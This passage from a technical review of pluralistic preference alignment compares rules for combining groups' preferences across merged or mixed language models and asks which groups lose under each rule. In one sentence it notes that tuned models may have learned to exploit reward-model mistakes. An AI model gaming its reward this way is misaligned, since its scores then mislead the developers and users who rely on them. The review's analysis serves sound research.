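Wang and colleagues first tried the method on the film-review task from MaxMin-RLHF, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The search gave a weight of 0.386 to the model tuned for positive reviews. This mixture scored better on the max-min objective than mixtures with six fixed weights spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and better than a model trained on the pooled preferences.

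The larger experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and compared answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Each cell of the table lists the win rates for these three qualities, in that order, as percentages against the model before preference tuning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the judges, and ties are excluded.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups, equal coefficients | 44.8, 59.4, 56.4 | 51.9, 53.7, 50.0 |
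| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6, 56.1, 51.4 | 46.1, 53.8, 54.8 |
| MPO | 46.3, 53.1, 54.1 | 54.9, 53.1, 57.1 |

MPO has the highest minimum in both columns. With the weak penalty, it gains 1.5 points on helpfulness over the soup and gives up 6.3 on harmlessness, which is the kind of trade max-min requires. All three methods still lose to the untuned model on helpfulness at that penalty. With the stronger penalty, MPO beats the soup on two qualities and nearly matches it on the third, so the difference is more than a trade between objectives. The soup's coefficients were never searched, and MaxMin-RLHF used three separate off-the-shelf reward models, so the table can't isolate the effect of choosing λ well. The three qualities are also ones that a single user might want together, rather than the wishes of opposed groups.

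With the weak penalty, the weight on the humorous model fell to almost zero because the harmless model already scored well on humour. A group can therefore have no weight in a max-min mixture and still be served adequately. It needs a positive weight only if it would otherwise be among the worst off.

MPO replaces a reinforcement learning run against several reward models with a search over a few numbers, but every group still needs its own tuned model. If the groups change, updating takes less compute than under MaxMin-RLHF, because the developer tunes one more model and searches again. As with any output mixing, several models have to run at inference, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra memory this takes. Merging the parameters at the λ that MPO finds would leave one model to run, but this works only under the conditions that make merging resemble output mixing.

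### Merges that favour whoever loses most

Several methods adjust the coefficients used to merge model parameters. Most of them merge skills, where every user wants the correct answer, so their results show how well reweighting works technically but not how it settles disagreements.

*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* describes NAMEx, a method for merging parts of a single network. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and normally sends each token to a few of them. NAMEx combines the experts at each layer into a base expert. It treats each expert as a group and uses the same bargaining rule as Nash-MTL, but with each expert's domain vector (the difference between its parameters and the base expert's) in place of a gradient.

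This weighting gives a long vector no extra influence, so it would undo the distortion that a high learning rate causes when a developer merges groups' models. In the earlier case of two task vectors at right angles, one five times as long as the other, the merged change would have a cosine of 0.71 with both. But utility here means only movement in a group's direction, and nobody has checked whether the group likes the resulting model. The reported gains are in the whole network's performance on tasks such as language modelling and image classification. An expert has no users of its own, so there is no worst-served group to measure.

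A more direct approach is to merge once, measure what each task lost, and merge again. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) do this in *Large-scale Model Merging via Recovery-aware Task Weighting* for up to 100 image-recognition tasks, which stand in for groups. Each task has its own tuned version of CLIP. For each task, they measure the fraction of labelled validation images that the task's own model classifies correctly but the merged model gets wrong. The task's weight in the second merge is proportional to this fraction raised to a power γ. At γ = 0 all tasks have equal weight, and a higher γ shifts weight towards the tasks that lost more.

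The table shows averages over eleven merging methods on the larger of two CLIP models. The last column shows how much accuracy each merge kept on the fifth of tasks it retained worst, as a percentage of the accuracy of those tasks' own models.

| Tasks merged | Mean accuracy, before and after | Worst fifth, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.7, 84.9 | 68.2, 82.7 |
| 50 | 70.3, 72.5 | 38.7, 53.3 |
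| 100 | 61.4, 62.4 | 24.5, 30.6 |

The remaining tasks lost 1.1 percentage points of retention on average. Shuffling the weights at random among the tasks produced no gain, so the benefit comes from giving more weight to the right tasks. Li and colleagues also tried counting all the merged model's mistakes, including those that the task's own model also makes, and the improvement was smaller in every setting. This supports measuring regret instead of low scores, at least for skills, because extra weight can't recover an ability that the task's own model never had.

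Li and colleagues choose γ by mean validation accuracy, so they favour the weak tasks only as far as this raises the average. This may not help a group with opposed values. In the worked example, an even output mix gives the groups 0.59 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.523. Moving weight to B until both get 0.52 lowers the mean to 0.521, so a developer who selected γ by the mean would leave the weights even. To implement max-min, the developer would have to select γ by the worst-served group's score.

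*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) comes closer to preferences. Its groups are four qualities rated in an existing dataset of answers: instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. It assigns each comparison to the quality on which the two answers' ratings differ most, and tunes a small adapter for each quality. It then merges the adapters as TIES-Merging does, except that a change gets up to twice the weight if it points in the direction that most improves the quality its adapter was tuned for.

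This step does not protect the weakest quality. Kim and Lee then train the merged model further on the preference data while pulling it towards the average of the four adapted models' outputs. This average is output mixing again, used here as a training target. A developer could likewise find λ with MPO and then train a single model to imitate the mixture.

The full method had the best average on all four models tested. On Qwen2.5-7B it reached 49.0, compared with 46.4 for an even merge of the same adapters and 41.2 before tuning. Honesty and truthfulness improved most. Instruction-following was the quality most likely to get worse, and on Llama-3.2-3B the score for obeying explicit formatting instructions fell from 36.6 to 34.4. That model's average still rose by more than nine points, so the average alone doesn't show the loss in one of the four qualities the method was meant to reconcile.

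*INTERCORRECT* (Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these papers that merges models for different groups of people. It merges speech recognisers for 18 demographic subgroups, defined by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic background and first language. Everyone wants an accurate transcript, so the problem is still one of accuracy rather than values. For each subgroup, the researchers tune only the linear layer that connects a speech encoder to a language model, and then they merge the results.

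They then look for people whom the merge may serve badly because they belong to two subgroups at once. The best variant works in four steps:

1. Find the subgroup with the most errors on each of the five demographic dimensions, and pair these subgroups across dimensions.
2. Merge the two models in each pair, and select the pairs where merging adds most errors for speakers in both subgroups, relative to the better of the two separate models.
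3. Tune each selected pair's merged model on speech from people in both subgroups.
4. Add the resulting parameter changes, with coefficients chosen on validation data, to the merge of all 18 models.

The base model got 7.38% of words wrong. Merging the subgroup models by TIES-Merging lowered this to 6.42%, and adding the corrections lowered it to 5.13%. Corrections for randomly chosen pairs gave 6.48%, slightly worse than TIES-Merging alone. Average error also fell along all five dimensions. But compared with the base model, the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups widened for age and for socioeconomic background. The worst-served subgroup may still have improved, but by less than the others. Max-min depends on that subgroup's own error rate, which can't be determined from the average or the gap.

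### Limits of choosing λ

The equivalence between rules and values of λ holds for output mixing, but a series of parameter merges reaches only some of the utilities that a single model could give the groups, as the counterexamples from Shi and colleagues showed. The endpoints of the series are models tuned on one reward alone, and *Bone Soups* (2025) reports that such a model isn't always the best by that reward. In its experiments, training on a single factuality reward moved the model away from the reference faster than training on a combination of rewards, and so reached the stopping threshold sooner. The paper instead merges models that were each trained on a different blend of the rewards. If the rewards came from groups, each model being merged would no longer belong to a single group.

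Merging with equal weights can also favour one goal over the other. *SPO* (2024) describes an equal-weight merge of two language models, one tuned for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. A model trained on the two goals in sequence won 79.0% of comparisons with the merge on general instructions, but only 41.2% on safety prompts. The harmless model seems to have dominated the merge. Searching over λ could shift the balance, but it can't find a good compromise if no value of λ gives one.

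The search needs evidence from every group. MPO needs no new judgements because it relies on each tuned model to represent its group. Checking whether the models do so, or searching over parameter merges whose behaviour no formula predicts, requires judgements that were not used in training. The reward models are a poor substitute because the tuned models may have learned to exploit their mistakes.

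The number of judgements needed depends on how sharply the outcome responds to λ. In the worked example at β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 gives the groups (0.59, 0.45) and λ = 0.4 gives (0.28, 0.74), so a developer who tried steps of 0.1 would miss the max-min policy by a wide margin. Distinguishing the max-min policy from the equal-weight Nash policy means detecting a gap of about 0.04 between the groups. If each judgement is a yes or no, about 1,250 per group would make that gap two standard errors. Collecting that many is expensive for a small group, and the difference between the two rules may not be worth the money. The difference between λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 is far easier to measure and matters much more to B.

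These judgements should be about text the merged model has written. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) tested three merging methods on sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, to steer them towards different human preferences. Merging sometimes produced passages of degenerate text even when overall performance appeared to improve.

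In an extreme case from MAPES, the merged Qwen2.5-7B, before the further training, won 0.3% of comparisons on a test of open-ended answers, down from 29.8% for the original model. Yet it scored 63.3% on a test of helpfulness preferences, slightly above the original's 62.7%. The second test measures only which of two existing answers the model assigns the higher probability, so a model that can no longer write properly can still do well on it. A plain average of the same adapters won 31.2% on the open-ended test, so the drop came from this particular way of merging. Hitit and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that current techniques mostly fail to extract useful updates from varied and possibly conflicting models.

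One λ also has to serve every prompt. This is less restrictive than it seems when max-min or Nash is applied to the groups' totals, because exchanging max and min works for totals too and yields one λ for all prompts. Under output mixing, different groups can still win on different prompts, because a group's model encodes stronger preferences on prompts where the group has more at stake. In the pair of mirrored prompts from the case for averaging, λ = 0.5 gives each group 0.59 on one prompt and 0.45 on the other.

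A single λ does fail when the developer wants to treat prompts differently for reasons that the models' preferences don't reflect. Examples are letting B decide questions about its own community, guaranteeing a minimum on every medical question, or spreading proportional shares over prompts that look alike. With output mixing, the developer can change λ from one prompt to the next. With parameter merging, each value of λ is a separate model, so the developer would need to store several merges and a rule for choosing between them. Setting weights separately for each parameter doesn't help, because the weights are still the same for every prompt once the merge is done. Kim and Lee use weights of this kind. They found that the four qualities called for changes of differing sign on about 71% of the parameters they examined, and concluded that one weight per adapter fits most parameters poorly.

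## Who loses under each rule

The losers in the worked example are easy to name because the utilities are exact. Developers have only estimates of utilities, and experiments that compare the rules directly often find that the group a rule is meant to protect does no better under it. Some losers also don't show up in the results, because their outcomes are averaged with those of the rest of their group.

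### Countries as groups

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four rules on Gemma-2-2B, one of the models the same researchers later used in *APPA*. In federated training, each group keeps its data private and sends the developer only scores for the model's answers. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys, and a small model predicted how each country would answer. The four rules were the average, the minimum, the maximum and the adaptive weights described earlier. The maximum rewards the model only for its best-served country. In this study, the adaptive weights switch to plain averaging once the countries' scores are nearly equal.

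Two measures describe how evenly a model serves the countries. The minimum alignment score is the score of the worst-served country. The fairness index takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the countries' scores on each question, and averages

1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²)

over the questions. It equals 1 when all countries score the same, however low that score is. Two countries that both score 0.3 have an index of 1, while scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.96, although both countries are far better off.

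In the task of ranking survey options, the rule with the higher fairness index did slightly worse for its worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues trained the model on Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, and then counted how often the model matched a country's ranking exactly. Under the minimum rule, the fairness index was 0.99, but the model matched the worst-served country's ranking only 28% of the time. Under the adaptive rule, the index was 0.97 and the worst-served country's ranking was matched 31% of the time.

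The index is especially hard to interpret for exact matches. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the share of countries the model matched on that question. An index of 0.99 should mean that the model matched nearly every country on nearly every question, yet it matched the average country on only about 30% of questions. Both figures can be right only if questions where the model matched nobody are dropped or counted as fair, or if the index is calculated from each country's average score. In any of these cases, a model can be wrong for every country on most questions and still get an almost perfect fairness score.

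The next table shows the worst-served country's score on a third measure, which gives credit for each option in the right position and more credit near the top. The paper calls this measure a Borda reward, but it isn't the Borda score from voting theory. The worst-served country's score was 0.41 before this stage of training.

| Reward used in training | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
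| Kendall's tau | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Position | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The maximum rule considers only the best-served country, yet it did better for the worst-served country than the minimum rule in all three rows. This makes sense for exact matches, because the minimum is 1 only if a single ranking matches every country. That seldom happens when countries differ, so the model gets almost no signal to learn from. The other differences are small, have no error bars and may be noise. On Kendall's tau itself, the rules rank as expected, with worst scores of 0.47 for the adaptive rule, 0.43 for the minimum and 0.40 for the average.

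Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule protects the worst-served group best, but part of that conclusion rests on an error. For models trained on the position reward, they give the adaptive rule's worst-group score as 0.61, which their results table lists as its average across countries. The table lists its worst-group score as 0.45, lower than the 0.47 for the averaging rule.

### People judging the results

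*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) tested three of the rules on people instead of predictions. Participants in the UK, four or five at a time, wrote opinions on political questions. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, drafted 16 consensus statements, and the participants rated the one selected by each rule. Each participant counts as a group of one in this report.

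No rule's pick scored reliably better than the others on that rule's own measure. The only comparison whose confidence interval excluded chance was the reversal described earlier, in which the utilitarian pick beat the egalitarian pick on the egalitarian measure. The researchers suggest that the utilitarian rule already raised the minimum, so the other rules could add little. On questions that divided a group, everyone at least mildly agreed with the utilitarian pick 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% for a statement drawn without selection.

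Both the setting and the method made it hard to detect a difference between the rules. In the main evaluation, about half the questions didn't divide the group, and on those the rules would mostly favor the same answers. All the candidate answers also came from one model that had read everyone's opinions, so they may not have included the extreme answers that separate the rules in the worked example. The null result is therefore weak evidence about groups whose wishes conflict directly.

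### Discarding dissent

Before any rule can combine groups, a developer has to decide what to do when people rate the same answer differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts involving gender. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and the raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers. The researchers then tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways.

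| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous ratings made training much less effective, but it also left only about 15% of the answers, or roughly 260. The result in the last row may therefore reflect a shortage of data more than the loss of minority views. The amount of data matters less when comparing averaging with majority voting, because each yields at most one rating per answer. If two people call an answer harmless and a third calls it very toxic, the third rating shifts the average but not the majority vote. The gap between 0.229 and 0.158 suggests that this information is useful.

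These results don't show that any group was better off, because a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of every tuned model's answers, and nobody asked the raters which model they preferred. Men had rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women had, so a model tuned to be much less toxic may suit women's standard but be too cautious for men's.

A single judge can make a group's judgement look poor. Black participants rated the answers 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. When Ali and colleagues trained separate models on each group's ratings, the judge scored the one trained on Black participants' ratings 0.046 lower on emotional awareness. That score reflects the judge's standard, and the model may have served Black participants just as well by their own.

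Averaging the ratings of one answer also differs from applying the averaging rule to groups. The experiment supports keeping dissent in the training data, but it does not settle which rule should combine the groups.

### Objectives in place of groups

Two recent comparisons include bargaining or coalition methods, but they combine rewards for different qualities of an answer rather than the preferences of different groups of people. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tests nine methods of combining rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness on mathematics problems, including a plain weighted sum and the bargaining method Nash-MTL. On two Qwen2.5 models, every method that learned anything, including Nash-MTL, ended at least 10 percentage points below its peak accuracy while the answers became clearer or shorter. On Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum lost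 accuracy this way. Which objective lost out therefore depended at least as much on the starting model as on the rule.

Accuracy was the hardest of the three objectives to improve. One Qwen2.5 model reached 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained on an equal sum of all three. A group whose wishes are harder to learn than other groups' could lose in the same way, even if every group has equal weight and their wishes don't directly conflict.

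The paper also gives a test for who gains from a small training step. To first order, the change in objective m is

η × Cov(rₘ, s)

where η is the size of the step, rₘ the reward for objective m and s the combined score. The covariance is over answers drawn from the current model. An objective gains if the answers with high combined scores also tend to be good by its own measure.

Suppose that in the worked example the reference model gives each answer equally often and the averaging rule provides the combined score. By this test, B then loses from the first step unless it has more than about 50.3% of the weight. B loses very slowly at first with equal weights, and quickly with population weights. A developer could run the test on each group's reward model before training begins. But it covers only the next step, and the accuracy losses above occurred even though the covariance was almost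 always positive.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Pareto-lenient consensus, a method that lets a majority of objectives override a minority. It starts from a weighted sum of how much each objective gains or loses from an answer, relative to the model's current average. If one objective loses while the others gain, the method shrinks the loss before adding it to the sum, and shrinks it more the larger the others' gain. The paper's rationale is that training can get stuck at a poor compromise, and that accepting a temporary loss for one objective may lead to a better result for all.

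In the worked example, the method discards the compromise, answer c. Suppose the utilities are exact, there is no KL penalty, the weights are equal, and leniency is as sharp as in the settings that worked well in the paper. Starting from the uniform reference model, answer a gives A 0.43 more than its current average and B 0.47 less, but the method gives B's loss almost no weight because A's gain is so large. The same happens with answer b, with the groups reversed. Answer c gives A only 0.13 more than its current average, so training favours it least of the three. The model drifts towards a coin toss between a and b. With population weights, it drifts towards the random-dictator lottery, which leaves both groups worse off than they need to be.

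Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades as training settles, under assumptions that include shrinking noise, but they acknowledge that it might last a long time in very random settings. A policy that keeps randomising between opposed answers creates such a setting. The objectives in their own experiments conflicted less. A language-model judge scored their 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than a rewarded soup on both helpfulness (5.71 against 4.03) and harmlessness (9.28 against 8.33).

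The helpfulness reward model gave the merged model, or soup, a score of −0.68, lower than either model tuned on a single objective (−0.35 and 1.91). Under the assumption behind rewarded soups, a merged model should score at least the weighted average of its ingredients' scores, which would be 0.78 if the soup merged those two models evenly. The soup also scored below both single-objective models in the 1-billion-parameter version. Groups whose values conflict more than helpfulness and harmlessness do would have little reason to expect that minimum.

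### Losers hidden by group averages

All the rules here take each group's utility as given, and that utility is an average over the group's members. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people who shared a gender, an ethnicity or a political leaning still disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Max-min across groups doesn't protect a dissenter within a group. Suppose one policy gives everybody 0.50. Another gives each of two groups an average of 0.54, but in the first group nine people in ten get 0.60 and the tenth gets 0. Max-min, the Nash rule with fallbacks of 0, and averaging with population weights all select the second policy. But averaging's choice doesn't depend on where the developer draws the group boundaries, since it adds up the same people however they are grouped.

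People who belong to two minorities can disappear even when the developer measures both. Take four equally large subgroups, defined by gender and by first language:

| | First language X | First language Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Men | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

Women, men and both language groups all average 0.6, so the fairness index is 1 and max-min has nothing to correct, even though half the population gets 0.4. Measuring each combination of gender and language separately would reveal this, but as more traits are added, each combination soon has too few people. With 1,095 raters, two genders, two countries, two ethnic groups, two political leanings and five age bands make 80 combinations, with an average of about 14 people in each. *INTERCORRECT*, the speech-recognition study, limited the problem by checking only pairs of subgroups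 that already had high error rates.

Where group labels are missing, a developer can try to find the groups by clustering annotators, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but a small group's cluster may fill up with people from other groups. Suppose 80% of annotators pick the more cautious answer 30% of the time, the other 20% pick it 70% of the time, and the developer already knows both reward models exactly. Each annotator judges five pairs. Assigning everyone to the reward model that best fits their choices misplaces 16% of each group. Since the majority is four times as large, 44% of the people in the minority's cluster belong to the majority, and the next reward model trained on that cluster will partly reflect the majority's preferences. With 20 pairs per person, the majority's share of the minority's cluster drops to 12%.

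Who loses also depends on the number of clusters. If there are three kinds of taste and the developer asks for two clusters, the smallest group joins whichever cluster fits it less badly, and no later step can recover it. Asking for more clusters creates a different problem under max-min, because the rule protects a cluster made of noise as much as a real group.

People who never annotate have no weight under any rule. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* is one of the few papers to measure what people lose when their opinions are left out. For some statements, the model was given only three or four of a group's five opinions, and participants weren't told. Those whose opinions were left out agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less, on a seven-point scale, than those whose opinions were included. Both sets of participants rated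 the quality of the writing about the same, so the difference seems to come from content. Everyone in the experiment came from the same pool of paid online participants. People who never join such a pool may differ more from its members than the excluded participants did, and they would then lose more.

Weighting can partly correct for low participation by some groups. Ali and colleagues report having too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities, and a developer could count each of those participants more than once. This assumes that the few who took part resemble those who didn't, and it magnifies their individual quirks. Proportional guarantees have the same weakness, because they depend on a group's share of whatever population the developer counted.

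### What each rule rewards people for misreporting

Annotators who know how a developer will use their judgements may slant them, and how much a group gains by lying depends on which rule the developer uses. Cai and colleagues describe a small literature that treats this as a game between the parties, including two studies of rules meant to make honest reporting worthwhile.

The earlier example of halving and doubling B's reward scale implies that a group can gain by inflating its scores under averaging and by deflating them under max-min. If max-min uses regret rather than utility, a group can gain by inflating its scores instead, because doubling every score also doubles the regret. Rescaling scores doesn't change the outcome under the Nash rule, but groups can still gain by overstating how much they value the fallback.

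Rescaling each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 prevents the simplest lies, but under both max-min and Nash bargaining a group can still gain by understating the value of a compromise. Suppose the groups have equal weights and B reports that the compromise, c, is worth 0.31 to it instead of 0.40. Both rules then select b more often to make up for B's apparent loss, which raises B's real utility from 0.54 to 0.57 under max-min and from 0.50 to 0.57 under Nash bargaining. B gains nothing under averaging, which still picks c.

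Under max-min, A can also raise its utility from 0.54 to 0.58 by reporting c as worth 0.61 instead of 0.70. If both groups do this, c no longer looks worth using, so the model tosses a coin between a and b. Each group then gets 0.50, less than the 0.54 each would have got if both had reported honestly.

Proportional shares give the best protection against other people's lies. The random-dictator lottery gives nobody a reason to lie, and the weighted Nash rule guarantees its floor to any group that reports honestly, whatever the others report. The proof uses the group's own utilities and requires only that the other groups' reported utilities aren't negative. With population weights, A can still gain by understating c. Reporting 0.61 raises A's utility from 0.80 to 0.85 and lowers B's from 0.27 to 0.21, but no report by A can push B below 0.20. The guarantee requires an honest count of people,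 because a group can enlarge its share by registering fake annotators.

These results assume that groups coordinate and know one another's preferences, which paid annotators rarely do. An organised campaign to rate a public chatbot's answers would come closer to meeting these assumptions. None of the experiments above measured strategic reporting by real annotators, so how much to expect is unknown.

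### Losers, conditions and evidence

None of the studies discussed so far compares averaging, max-min, Nash bargaining and proportional shares on merged models with judgements from real groups. The consensus-statement experiment used real people and three of the rules, but did not merge models. *INTERCORRECT* merged models for real demographic groups, but those groups all wanted the same thing. Tan and colleagues included a merged model, but their objectives were qualities of an answer rather than the preferences of groups. The table therefore combines different kinds of evidence. "Calculation" means the result follows from the rule's formula in the worked example.

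| Rule | Typical loser | When they lose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A small group with opposed tastes | Everyone else's total gain exceeds the group's loss | Calculation; preferences estimated from human choices, under which some annotators did worse than with random answers |
| Pooled RLHF | People with a lot at stake | The comparisons record who wins but not by how much | Proof, for worst cases |
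| Max-min | Every group except the worst-served | One group is hard to please, or noise makes it look badly served | Calculation; simulations with predicted preferences, with mixed results |
| Nash bargaining | The group with the worse fallback | The developer's choice of fallback already favours the others | Calculation; one human test, which found no reliable advantage |
| Proportional shares | Small groups, and groups whose favourite answer the developer rules out | The group's share is small, or its remaining options are poor | Proof of the floor; simulations with real people's rankings |
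| Merging with a fixed λ | The group with the shorter task vector, or any group when the models are far apart | Training settings differ, or the merged network loses abilities | Proofs for idealised models; experiments on tasks and objectives, not on groups with opposed values |
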